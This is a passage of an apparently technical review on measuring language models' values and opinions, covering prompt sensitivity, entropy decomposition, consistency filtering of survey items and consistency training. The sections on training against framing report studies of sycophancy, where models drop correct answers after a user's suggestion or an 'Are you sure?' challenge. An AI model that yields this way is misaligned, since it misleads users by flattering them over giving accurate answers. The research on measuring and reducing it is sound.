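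Shen and colleagues warn against judging a method by stability alone. A scoring rule that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but reveal nothing about the model. They therefore also compared the distributions with the models' ratings of actions, and tested whether the distributions respond to relevant information by telling the models to answer as someone from one of six countries. With almost every model and method, naming the country brought the answers closer to that country's survey results. Token probabilities usually improved the most. For several models, including Llama 3.1 70B, the sampled text hardly changed, so stable text answers can also mean that a method fails to pick up relevant information.

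### Three meanings of spread

A report that a model "answers yes 60% of the time" can describe three different situations:

- *randomness within one wording*: the model says yes in 60% of its replies to the same prompt;
- *disagreement between wordings*: it always says yes to 60% of the paraphrases and always says no to the rest;
- *a simulated population*: it says or implies that 60% of some group of people would say yes.

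Randomness within wordings and disagreement between them describe the model's own answers, whereas a simulated population shows how well the model can reproduce other people's opinions. Most of the work on stated percentages is about simulated populations. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats or the people of a particular country. GPT-4's stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.229 from the real survey results, compared with 0.550 for its token probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, which is closer to the survey results than GPT-4's token probabilities were.

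Newer models also describe distributions better than they sample from them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but stated the percentages correctly when asked for them. They also had it answer opinion questions as 100 different Americans. When they repeated a sample of these prompts 50 times each, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the percentages in a single call.

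Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of these tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A 70:30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2. Training seems to be partly responsible. For the open model OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 before instruction training and rose with each training stage, reaching 0.44.

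*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that stated percentages were more accurate than sampled answers for most general-purpose models, but not for models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for percentages.

Stated percentages are still a poor estimate of what a model itself values. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from different countries. The option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions, and about as often when the prompt named no country. Stated percentages were not much better than token probabilities at identifying the most common human answer, but they matched the shape of the human distribution more closely. On a scale where an even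 spread scores 1, human answers had an average entropy (a measure of spread, defined below) of about 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were much more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that the top answer usually matches the model's own. Across six models, the match rate rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the total variation distance from human opinion rose only from 0.29 to 0.34. The average could be useful for simulating a survey, but it is hard to interpret as an estimate of the model's values because it mixes the model's own answers with its predictions about other people.

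Jang and colleagues use variation between prompts as a substitute for disagreement between people. To make simulated people differ more, they randomise the option order, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description in the prompt. This reduced the total variation distance between simulated and human answers from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. They acknowledge that almost any added spread would bring such uniform answers closer to human data, but they have some evidence that the spread is not arbitrary. For the gap between Democrats and Republicans on each question, the correlation between simulated and real data rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Someone measuring the model's own values should still report these shifts as sensitivity to the prompt, not as a range of opinion.

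### Splitting the entropy

To separate randomness within wordings from disagreement between them, one can split the entropy of the average distribution. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the options. It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two options. For equally weighted wordings,

> entropy of the average distribution = average entropy within wordings + disagreement between wordings

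The last term is the *mutual information* between the wording and the answer, or how much knowing the wording helps to predict the answer. Here are two invented models that both average 50% yes, with the white-lie example from earlier for comparison:

| Model | Total | Within wordings | Between wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% yes under every wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always yes under half of the wordings, always no under the others | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
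| White-lie example (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

One model's answers are split under each wording, while the other model gives a consistent answer under each wording but reverses it when the wording changes. In the white-lie example, wording accounts for about a quarter of the entropy (0.23 of 0.88). The 0.23 equals one minus the consistency score of 0.77 computed earlier with the MoralChoice formula.

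*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the share due to wording the prompt sensitivity ratio. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then computes the ratio from variances instead of entropies, because entropy treats any two different answers as equally far apart. Entropy has the same problem with rating scales. A model that alternates between "very important" and "rather important" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one that alternates between "very important" and "not at all important". If the answers are scored from 0 to 1, the first model's variance is 0.03 and the second's is 0.25.

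The names of the two parts often cause confusion. Cox and colleagues call disagreement between wordings "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning a gap in the model's knowledge, and randomness within a wording "aleatoric", meaning irreducible chance. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that varies the input in a similar way but swaps the labels, on the grounds that disagreement between readings of an ambiguous question comes from the question and not from the model. The terms "within wordings" and "between wordings" avoid this confusion.

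The split also needs more repeats than an average does. With one reply per wording, each wording appears to always produce the same answer, so the undecided model looks the same as the one that reverses. With five replies per wording, the split would still wrongly assign about 0.17 bits of the undecided model's entropy to disagreement between wordings, and with ten, about 0.08. To learn why answers vary, a researcher therefore has to repeat each wording several times or read the token probabilities.

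### Measuring at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness between repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues against doing this just to reduce noise. Its examples involve true-or-false tests, but they apply directly to measuring values.

Suppose a model's probability of choosing the secular option is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The average is 0.5 and the variance between items is 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The average is still 0.5, but the variance between items triples to 1/4. Repeating each item more times can't reduce this variance, because the model gives the same answer to that item every time.

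The average can also change. If the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1, their average is 2/3. At temperature zero, three-quarters of the items round up to 1 and the rest round down to 0, so the average becomes 3/4. The variance between items rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. A model that leans only slightly towards the secular option, with a probability of 0.6 on every item, would score 1.0.

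Miller recommends using token probabilities when the model answers without reasoning, and sampling repeatedly otherwise. In his first example, sampling each item twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and sampling it four times cuts the variance by half. Using token probabilities cuts it by two-thirds, which is the most that repeated sampling could reduce it.

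He accepts that temperature zero is right when that is the setting one wants to study, for example because a product uses it. The distortion is smaller for models that already give the same answer almost every time, as GPT-4o did in tests by Jang and colleagues. It can still be large, as it was for the Mistral model that Libovický tested with greedy decoding.

Deterministic settings can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and Ahmad used them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their test of random variation, because Anthropic's service doesn't let users set a random seed. The model's measured variation was zero on every question, so they treat its noise-to-signal ratios as lower bounds.

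### Variation that carries information

So far, any change in a model's answers across prompts has counted as error. *Repertoires, Not Scores*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that a culturally competent speaker should show some of this variation. It draws on sociologists who see culture as a repertoire that people use differently in different situations, rather than a fixed set of values. Its example is the indirect request. How directly someone should ask for a favour depends on who they are asking, so a model that always gave the same answer would be less competent.

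The paper proposes two criteria. *Repertoire alignment* compares the model's answer distribution with that of people in the same context. *Persistence* compares two kinds of change:

> persistence = shift in preference across meaningful contexts / shift across incidental changes to the prompt

Suppose a model accepts a white lie about a friend's gift with probability 0.85 and one about a patient's diagnosis with probability 0.15, both averaged over paraphrases. If the probability typically differs by 0.10 between paraphrases within each context, the persistence is 0.70/0.10 = 7. If another model's probability differs by 0.20 both between contexts and between paraphrases, its persistence is 1, and its apparent adaptation to context could be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

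Because persistence is a ratio, it can be high even when both shifts are small. A model that shifts by 0.02 between contexts and 0.002 between paraphrases has a persistence of 10, higher than the 7 above, although its answers barely differ between a friend and a patient. For a model that never changes its answer, the ratio is undefined. Reporting both shifts along with the ratio is safer. Persistence also doesn't measure whether the model adapts in the right direction. Repertoire alignment does, but it requires human answers for each context, and standard questions such as "How important is religion in your life?" don't specify a context.

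Researchers can average answers over incidental changes to a prompt, such as option order, labels, spacing and close paraphrases. These changes should not affect the answer, so averaging over them reduces error. Changes to the speakers' relationship, the stakes or the model's role are meaningful because they can justify a different answer. Averaging over them would hide a pattern the researcher may want to measure. In GYROval, for instance, a single average over roles would conceal how much higher models score when judging someone's behaviour than when acting themselves.

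The argument does not account for the most damaging evidence of instability. Khan and colleagues changed models' answers just by reversing the order of the options, and no theory of culture gives a reason to value religion less when "not at all important" is listed first.

Tone is harder to classify. Nguyen and Ahmad treat the difference between a friendly and a combative system prompt as noise, but people do adjust what they say to the tone of a conversation. A researcher can average over paraphrases within each tone and report the tones separately. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by no more than 0.11.

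## Selecting items that get consistent answers

Averaging over prompt variants keeps every item, including those on which the model's answer keeps changing. *Consistency filtering* instead removes those items. The researcher asks each item under a set of perturbations, such as paraphrases, swapped labels and a negated statement, and computes the value profile only from the items that get consistent answers. The profile then depends much less on wording. But filtering is most likely to remove the items on which the model is undecided, so the profile mainly describes the model's settled positions.

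### Five tests for political statements

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* to find out whether language models hold political views. They took 239 statements, such as "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily," from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These questionnaires show voters the party whose positions are closest to their own.

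ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers then wrote a negated version and a version that reversed the meaning without a negation, such as "less heavily" for "more heavily". Ceron and colleagues combined the original and these five versions with six instructions, each with the answer labels in both orders. They sampled 30 answers to each of the resulting 17,208 prompts.

Under a given instruction, a statement had to pass five tests:

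- *sampling*: the 95% confidence interval for the share of "agree" answers lies entirely above 0.55 or below 0.45, which takes about 22 matching answers out of 30;
- *paraphrase*: the paraphrases get the same answer as the original;
- *negation*: the negated statement gets the opposite answer;
- *opposite*: the reversed statement gets the opposite answer;
- *label order*: swapping the labels leaves the answer unchanged.

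Llama 2 70B passed the sampling test on more than 80% of the statements, but Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 passed it on about 40%. The table compares answers to a sample of 50 original statements with answers to three kinds of variant. Six students also answered this sample. The table measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers, 0 means chance-level agreement, and −1 means every answer flipped. A consistent respondent would score near 1 on paraphrases and near −1 in the next two columns. The last column gives the share of all 239 statements that got the same answer under all six instructions.

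| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer under all instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

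Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but did far worse on negation. If "agree" and "disagree" are equally common, a kappa of −0.36 means it failed to reverse its answer on about 32% of the statements, compared with about 16% for the students. As with reverse-keyed items, some of these failures probably come from poor handling of negation. The opposite test can also reject a coherent view, such as wanting to keep the tax on air traffic as it is.

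### How the political conclusions changed

Earlier studies had reported that language models lean left. After filtering, the models' answers still matched left-wing parties best. On the remaining statements that Llama 2 70B rejected, its answers matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones. But the two smallest models had fewer than six remaining statements on most policy issues. Ceron and colleagues therefore concluded that the left-wing lean was reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, which in their study were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

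Splitting the statements by issue gave further evidence against a single worldview. The medium and large models' answers favored a bigger welfare state and a liberal society. Answers from Llama 2 13B and the two largest models also favored law-and-order policies, which are usually associated with the right. The models' answers on migration generally showed no clear leaning.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their pass rates are out of date. Later work still uses the statements and tests but applies them differently. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran the tests on 15 models in five languages and used the results to exclude whole models. They kept the six that passed at least half of the tests on average, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, and found few differences between languages. They say this threshold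 guarantees robust stances, but a model could pass half of the tests and still contradict itself on many statements.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) dropped the filter. They gave OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia 72 versions of each statement, sampled 30 answers to each version, and averaged the 2,160 answers into a stance between −1 and 1. A statement to which a model gives conflicting answers therefore stays in the profile, with a stance near 0. Most of these models had almost no stance on law and order. Because the models also differed from those tested in 2024, it is unclear whether filtering contributed to the firmer result that year.

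A newer benchmark, WorldPOLL, still filters item by item. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, about them. Each model answered five multiple-choice prompts about a post, then wrote a reply to it and a comment to go with a repost. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers had to agree, with none on the opposing side. They then dropped the post if the three methods produced both support and opposition, or if no two of them gave the same stance. In a check with Gemma 3 12B, 73% of 2,000 cases had at least four matching multiple-choice answers. The reply and the comment both agreed with those answers in only 49% of these cases.

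WorldPOLL also shows that a consistency filter can miss a model's tendency to agree with everything. Its five multiple-choice prompts ask about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, so a model that always agrees gives consistent answers and passes the filter. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed any political group, and Osman and colleagues suspect a general tendency to agree. Ceron's negation test would have detected this, as reverse-keyed items do.

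### Losing the undecided items

Suppose a filter keeps an item only if at least nine of ten independent prompt variants get the same answer. The chance of passing depends on how often the model chooses its preferred option:

| Probability of the preferred option | Chance that the item passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

Suppose a model chooses the secular option with probability 0.9 on 40 items and 0.5 on another 60, which averages 0.66. About 31 items pass the filter, 29 or 30 of them from the group of 40, and the average over the items that pass is 0.88. The filter makes a mild secular lean look like a strong one.

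Filtering can even reverse the direction of a profile. Suppose another model chooses the secular option with probability 0.7 on 70 items and 0.1 on 30. Its average over all items is 0.52, which is almost balanced but slightly secular. The filter keeps about 22 of the 30 items on which the model strongly favors the religious option but only ten or eleven of the other 70, so the average falls to 0.29.

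These figures apply when the variants are independent. If the ten variants are near-copies of one another, undecided items pass more often, which makes the filter less harmful but also a weaker test of consistency.

The same pattern appears in real data. Osman and colleagues found that few neutral or uncertain answers stayed consistent across the three methods, so the surviving stances were nearly all for or against. For Gemma 3 12B, the five multiple-choice prompts agreed 50% of the time, but 68% of the time with the "neutral" and "not sure" answers left out. Much of what the filter treats as inconsistency is therefore movement between a neutral answer and a mild opinion. On a survey like MoralChoice, a filter would mainly remove the ambiguous scenarios, which reveal the most about how a model weighs competing values.

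The scoring rule also affects how firm the final numbers look. Ceron and colleagues (2024) divided by the total number of statements on an issue, including the excluded ones. A model that supports a bigger welfare state on every remaining statement would score about 0.5 instead of 1 if half of the statements had been excluded. This avoids exaggerating the model's commitment, but they acknowledge that it makes a score near zero ambiguous. The model may support and oppose the policy equally often, or it may have too few remaining answers. They therefore marked every issue on which a model had fewer than six reliable statements.

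### Comparing models on different items

When researchers filter items separately for each model, each model is scored on a different set. One set may contain mostly statements about welfare and another mostly statements about crime, so a difference between the models' scores could come from the statements rather than the models' values. Didenko and colleagues point out a similar problem in CDEval, an earlier cultural benchmark. It weighted its prompt templates separately for each model, so different models were effectively scored on different mixes of prompts.

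A consistency filter will probably remove more items on some topics than on others. Applied to Llama 3's answers in the study by Moore and colleagues, it would remove many of the items on euthanasia and keep those on women's rights. A model that answered the euthanasia items more consistently would be left with a different mix of topics.

Comparing models only on the items that all of them answer consistently solves this, but few items may remain. If five models each answer 40% of 239 statements consistently, and consistency in one model is unrelated to consistency in the others, only two or three statements remain. At 80%, 78 remain. The overlap should be larger in practice because some statements are easy for every model, but those are also the least likely to distinguish between models.

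Excluding whole models, as Weeber and colleagues did, keeps the questionnaire the same for the remaining models, but the conclusions then apply only to consistent models. For a comparison of many models, it is usually safer to score every model on all the items and report its consistency alongside the score.

### Testing the survivors on new variants

Selected items look more consistent on the variants used to select them than they really are. An item on which the model chooses the secular option 70% of the time is selected only when nine or ten of its ten answers happen to match. Its secular share on those variants averages about 0.92, but on ten new variants it would average 0.70. In the example with 31 surviving items, the average would be 0.93 on the selection variants and 0.88 on new ones.

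A researcher can avoid this second error by using half of the variants to select items and the other half to compute the profile. The two halves should come from different writers so that they don't share habits of wording. The profile will still cover only the questions that the model answers consistently, because splitting the variants doesn't restore the items that were dropped.

Ceron and colleagues provide a partial check of this kind. After filtering, stances on policy issues varied less between instructions for every model except GPT-3.5. The selection tests did not require this consistency, because a statement had to pass them within one instruction, not across all six. But the scoring rule could explain some of the reduction, since scores that move towards zero also move closer together.

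### Whether an inconsistent answer is a position

The main argument for filtering is that an answer that changes with the wording doesn't express a position worth scoring. Survey researchers have made a similar argument about people since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents gave almost unrelated answers to the same question months apart. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered anyway. On this view, averaging a model's contradictory answers doesn't measure a value the model holds.

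*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the human raters whose judgments developers use to train language models. It distinguishes *non-attitudes*, where the rater has no preference, from *constructed preferences*, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A rater who gives very different ratings to the same routine greeting probably has no preference about it, but one who chooses the same answer out of two in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference.

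They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, but think partly consistent answers can be useful if researchers weight them appropriately. In their own data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. They filtered people rather than questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to value profiles.

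A language model can be inconsistent for other reasons too. Osman and colleagues examined 30 cases in which the three methods disagreed and classified the 90 responses. They found 22 weak or hedged opinions, ten responses that missed the main point of the post, nine that cited missing context, five refusals, and three labelling errors by the model that classified the responses. The hedged responses still express opinions, but the labelling errors provide no information about the tested model's values.

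Whether to drop items that get inconsistent answers should depend on the purpose of the estimate. A developer who wants to know what users will hear about abortion should keep an item that gets "yes" half of the time, because half of the users will hear "yes". A researcher who wants to claim that a model is pro-choice has good reason to exclude that item, as long as they report how many items they excluded.

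In WorldPOLL, GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and consistently opposed 17. Reporting only that it opposed 81% of the posts on which it took a consistent side would be accurate, but it would hide the other 79 posts, most of which got inconsistent answers. Osman and colleagues avoid this by reporting support and opposition as shares of all 100 posts. A researcher can also report the average over all items alongside the average over the filtered items, or give a reliability figure for each item, as Hung did for each outcome in his study of model welfare.

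### Selecting items by how people answer them

Consistency doesn't show that an item measures the value in its label. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings of the wrong thing. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by keeping an item if people's reactions to it are related to their scores on an established values questionnaire.

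Han and colleagues started with 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or a Reddit forum. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, which made 520 items. The researchers recruited 681 people, about 46 per item, to rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The participants also completed the PVQ-21, a 21-item questionnaire that measures ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and tradition. For each value, the researchers kept the items whose ratings correlated at 0.3 or higher with participants' scores on that value, with *p* < 0.05.

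The approach has a clear advantage over judging an item by reading it. Han and colleagues had people rate texts from two older datasets in the same way, and only 5% of the texts in one and 10% in the other were related to the values in their labels. When they asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a particular value, about 11% of the replies met this standard.

However, a correlation of 0.3 among 46 people is not strong evidence for a single item. A correlation at least that large, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With 520 items and ten values there are 5,200 correlations, so chance alone could produce up to about 220 that large. Han and colleagues found 549, so as many as 40% might be flukes. They also cite the selected items' correlations as evidence of validity, although the selection rule guarantees them. Here too the remedy is fresh data, from a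 new group of people.

Each model answers the same question about every item. To score the model, its ratings are averaged over three wordings and two option orders, and its average rating over all items is subtracted. Across 44 models, ratings of the items for each value were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96. But every selected item is scored in the same direction, and Meyer and colleagues showed that a general tendency to give high or low ratings can produce high alphas on such scales.

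Since the rule uses only human answers, every model gets the same items, and a model's undecided answers stay in its score. But the rule provides no evidence that a model's answers are stable. It also assumes that an item related to benevolence among English-speaking participants means the same thing when a language model rates it. A person who identifies with a generous reply probably has some history of generosity, but a model may rate the reply highly just because it resembles the answers its developers rewarded.

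## Training models to answer consistently

*Consistency training* rewards a model for giving the same output to prompts with the same meaning. Unlike consistency filtering, which drops the questions that a model answers inconsistently, it changes the model itself. This can make answers much more consistent, but the researcher is then no longer measuring the original model, and the new model's answers may differ from the original's average.

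A limited search found no study that trains models to answer questions about values or opinions consistently. The evidence on consistency training comes from language comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and recommendations. The closest work on opinions, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), trains models to predict how people answer surveys, which rewards matching human answers rather than giving the same answer across different wordings.

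### The objective and what it leaves open

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

> loss = E[ *d*( *f*(*x*, τ₁), *f*(*x*, τ₂) ) ]

Here *x* is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, *f* is the quantity that has to agree between them, and *d* measures distance. Training lowers the average distance over many questions and pairs of presentations. If *f* is the probability of "yes" and *d* is the squared difference, a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.2 under another has a loss of 0.49 on that pair.

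The researcher must choose versions that ask the same question, or the model learns to ignore a difference that matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misread a survey question when it saw only the incomplete stem, and wrote five paraphrases that didn't fit the original answer options. When it also saw the options, all five paraphrases kept the meaning.

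The formula also doesn't determine which answer the model should settle on. In the white-lie example, the shares of "yes" replies were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Training could make them equal in several ways:

| What the model learns | "Yes" under every wording |
| --- | --- |
| The average of its earlier answers | 0.70 |
| Its majority answer | 1.00 |
| Its earlier answer to the "deceive" wording | 0.20 |
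| To say no to everything | 0 |

All of these bring the loss to zero if *f* is the probability of "yes", but only the average leaves the value estimate unchanged.

If *f* is instead a sampled reply, even the average doesn't bring the loss to zero. Two replies from a model that says yes 70% of the time, regardless of wording, will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. The loss reaches zero only when the model always says yes or always says no. Rewarding matching replies therefore removes randomness within a wording as well as disagreement between wordings, and a model with a mixed view ends up looking certain.

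### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the majority answer as the target. Their method needs several prompt templates per question but no correct answers for the training itself:

1. Put the question into every template and record the model's most probable answer under each.
2. Count the votes. An answer with more than half of them becomes the *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the correct answer. If no answer has a majority, skip the question.
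3. Train the model to give the pseudo-label under every template.
4. Take the templates under which the model chose the pseudo-label most confidently and average their output distributions. Pull the distributions under the other templates towards this average, and pull the confident ones closer together.

In the white-lie example, the majority answer is "yes", given for four of the five wordings, so "yes" becomes the pseudo-label. Step 3 then pushes all five probabilities towards 1. If the two wordings with a probability of 0.9 form the confident group, step 4 also pushes the probability of 0.2 towards 0.9.

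Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. They measured correctness with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows averages over the datasets for Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model.

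| Training | Agreement | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority vote only (steps 1–3) | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Full method | 78.5% | 56.5 |

The vote accounts for all of the gain in agreement and most of the gain in correctness. *Swarm distillation*, an earlier method that pulls the distributions under all templates towards their average, had almost no effect. This is unfortunate for value questions, because the average is the target that would preserve the original estimate.

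The gains partly carried over to new material. When Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. They also held back five templates on each of four datasets and trained on others. Agreement on the held-back templates generally improved as the number of training templates grew. However, the comparison with 15 training templates seems to include the held-back ones, because it uses datasets that have only 15 in total, so only the results with five and ten show how well the gains carry over to unseen templates.

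A second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained 14.2 points in agreement. The study does not show whether much larger models would gain as much, or whether the method works for free text.

Hejabi and colleagues also used correct answers indirectly when they chose the final version of each model by its F1 score on validation questions. A researcher training on value questions would have no correct answers to use as a check against a bad majority answer.

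The check matters because agreement can rise even when the majority is wrong. A majority label existed for 93.9% of the validation questions, but it was unreliable on three of the datasets. On one of them, WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised agreement from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from about 11 to 10.

### Resistance to framing

Other methods use the model's answer to a plain version of the prompt as the target, instead of a vote. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, often with written reasoning. They then added a remark from the user suggesting that a randomly chosen option is correct, and trained the model to still give its original answer. This is output-level training, because it matches the text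 the model writes.

The effect was measured by comparing how often the model picked a particular wrong answer with and without a prompt that pointed towards it. For "Are you sure?" and swapped answers, the measure was how often the answer changed. The control model had the same amount of training on its own answers to plain prompts.

| Influence on the answer | Before | Control | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
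| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two answers swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training against one kind of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, clearly reduced the other kind in the table, but it did not reduce slot preference. The figure for slot preference is how often GPT-3.5 changed its choice of the better of two replies when their order was swapped, and it stayed at about half. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training didn't help because the swapping test had no added text for the model to learn to ignore. Researchers still have to balance the order of the options after such training.

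Training on more varied prompts reduced the bias further. Chua and colleagues trained on 64 slightly different versions of the user's remark, written by GPT-4, after which 63% of the original bias from influences left out of training remained. When they used only one version, 80% remained.

Activation-level training matches the model's internal states rather than its replies. Africa and Mani describe a 2025 method by Irpan and colleagues in which the researcher records the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) on the plain prompt and keeps them fixed as the target. Training then reduces the squared distance between this target and the model's activations on the prompt with the added remark.

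Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four places to enforce agreement:

- the output text, as in the work of Chua and colleagues;
- the residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to;
- the hidden units of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately;
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

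One experiment compared four training methods for reducing sycophancy in five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On held-out questions, training on attention weights left about 2% of the original bias, and training on MLP units left 19%. Both methods removed substantially more bias than output-level training. On another test, based on MMLU, matching the residual stream worked best and left 3%. However, none of the four methods worked well on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, so a method that succeeds on one test of framing may still fail on another.

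The three internal methods had different targets but changed the model in a similar way. In one experiment on Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues copied a single middle-layer activation from a model trained by one of these methods into the untrained model. They used questions on which the untrained model had accepted the user's wrong suggestion and the trained model had not. Copying the activation recovered 78% of the accuracy gain.

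Their two new methods, for attention weights and MLP units, compare activations at positions where both prompts contain the same text. This is suited to prompts that differ only by an added remark. But a paraphrase may share few words with the original, and reordering the options changes the text before each one. Output-level training therefore seems better suited to most of the prompt variants that affect value estimates.

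### Training on paraphrases and recommendations

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it, and check that both versions lead to the same option before answering. On general knowledge questions, the average standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across three wordings fell from about 0.22 to 0.16. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, because Choi kept only questions that this model had answered inconsistently. Any change to the model would probably have made it seem more consistent on those questions.

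On mathematics, Llama's consistency improved but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, while its answers became slightly less consistent. Consistency and accuracy can therefore change in opposite directions, even when every question has a right answer.

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) study the closest case to a value question, job and investment advice, where there is no single correct answer. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, on groups of prompts that differ only in phrasing or in the user's gender. Replies were rewarded for being informative and for staying stable across the group. They report that a small Llama 3 model varied less after training.

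Their definition of consistency is too weak for values, though. It requires only equal information content, which they measure by entropy, and two replies can have the same entropy while recommending different jobs. A firm yes and a firm no to whether a white lie is acceptable also have the same entropy. A reward for consistent values would have to compare the positions expressed in the answers.

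### A steadier model is a different model

Suppose a researcher applies majority voting to the white-lie question and the training works perfectly. The model now says yes under every wording, so a new survey gives 1.00. That figure is accurate for the trained model but 0.30 too high for the original model, whose average was 0.70. A researcher who only wants to know the majority answer can count the votes without training anything.

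Voting also magnifies the effect of the researcher's choice of wordings. If the researcher replaced the first two paraphrases, which have shares of 0.9 and 0.8, with two more that contain the word "deceive" and get 0.2 each, the average would fall from 0.70 to 0.44. The majority would switch from yes, by four to one, to no, by three to two, so the trained model would go from always accepting white lies to always rejecting them.

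The rule that skips questions without a majority gives little protection here, because with two options and an odd number of templates, one option always has a majority. If a model answers yes with probability 0.51 under three wordings and 0.49 under two, its average is 0.502, but Flip-Flop Consistency would train it to answer yes every time. A stricter threshold, such as nine votes in ten, would skip more of the questions on which the model is undecided, but would leave fewer questions for training.

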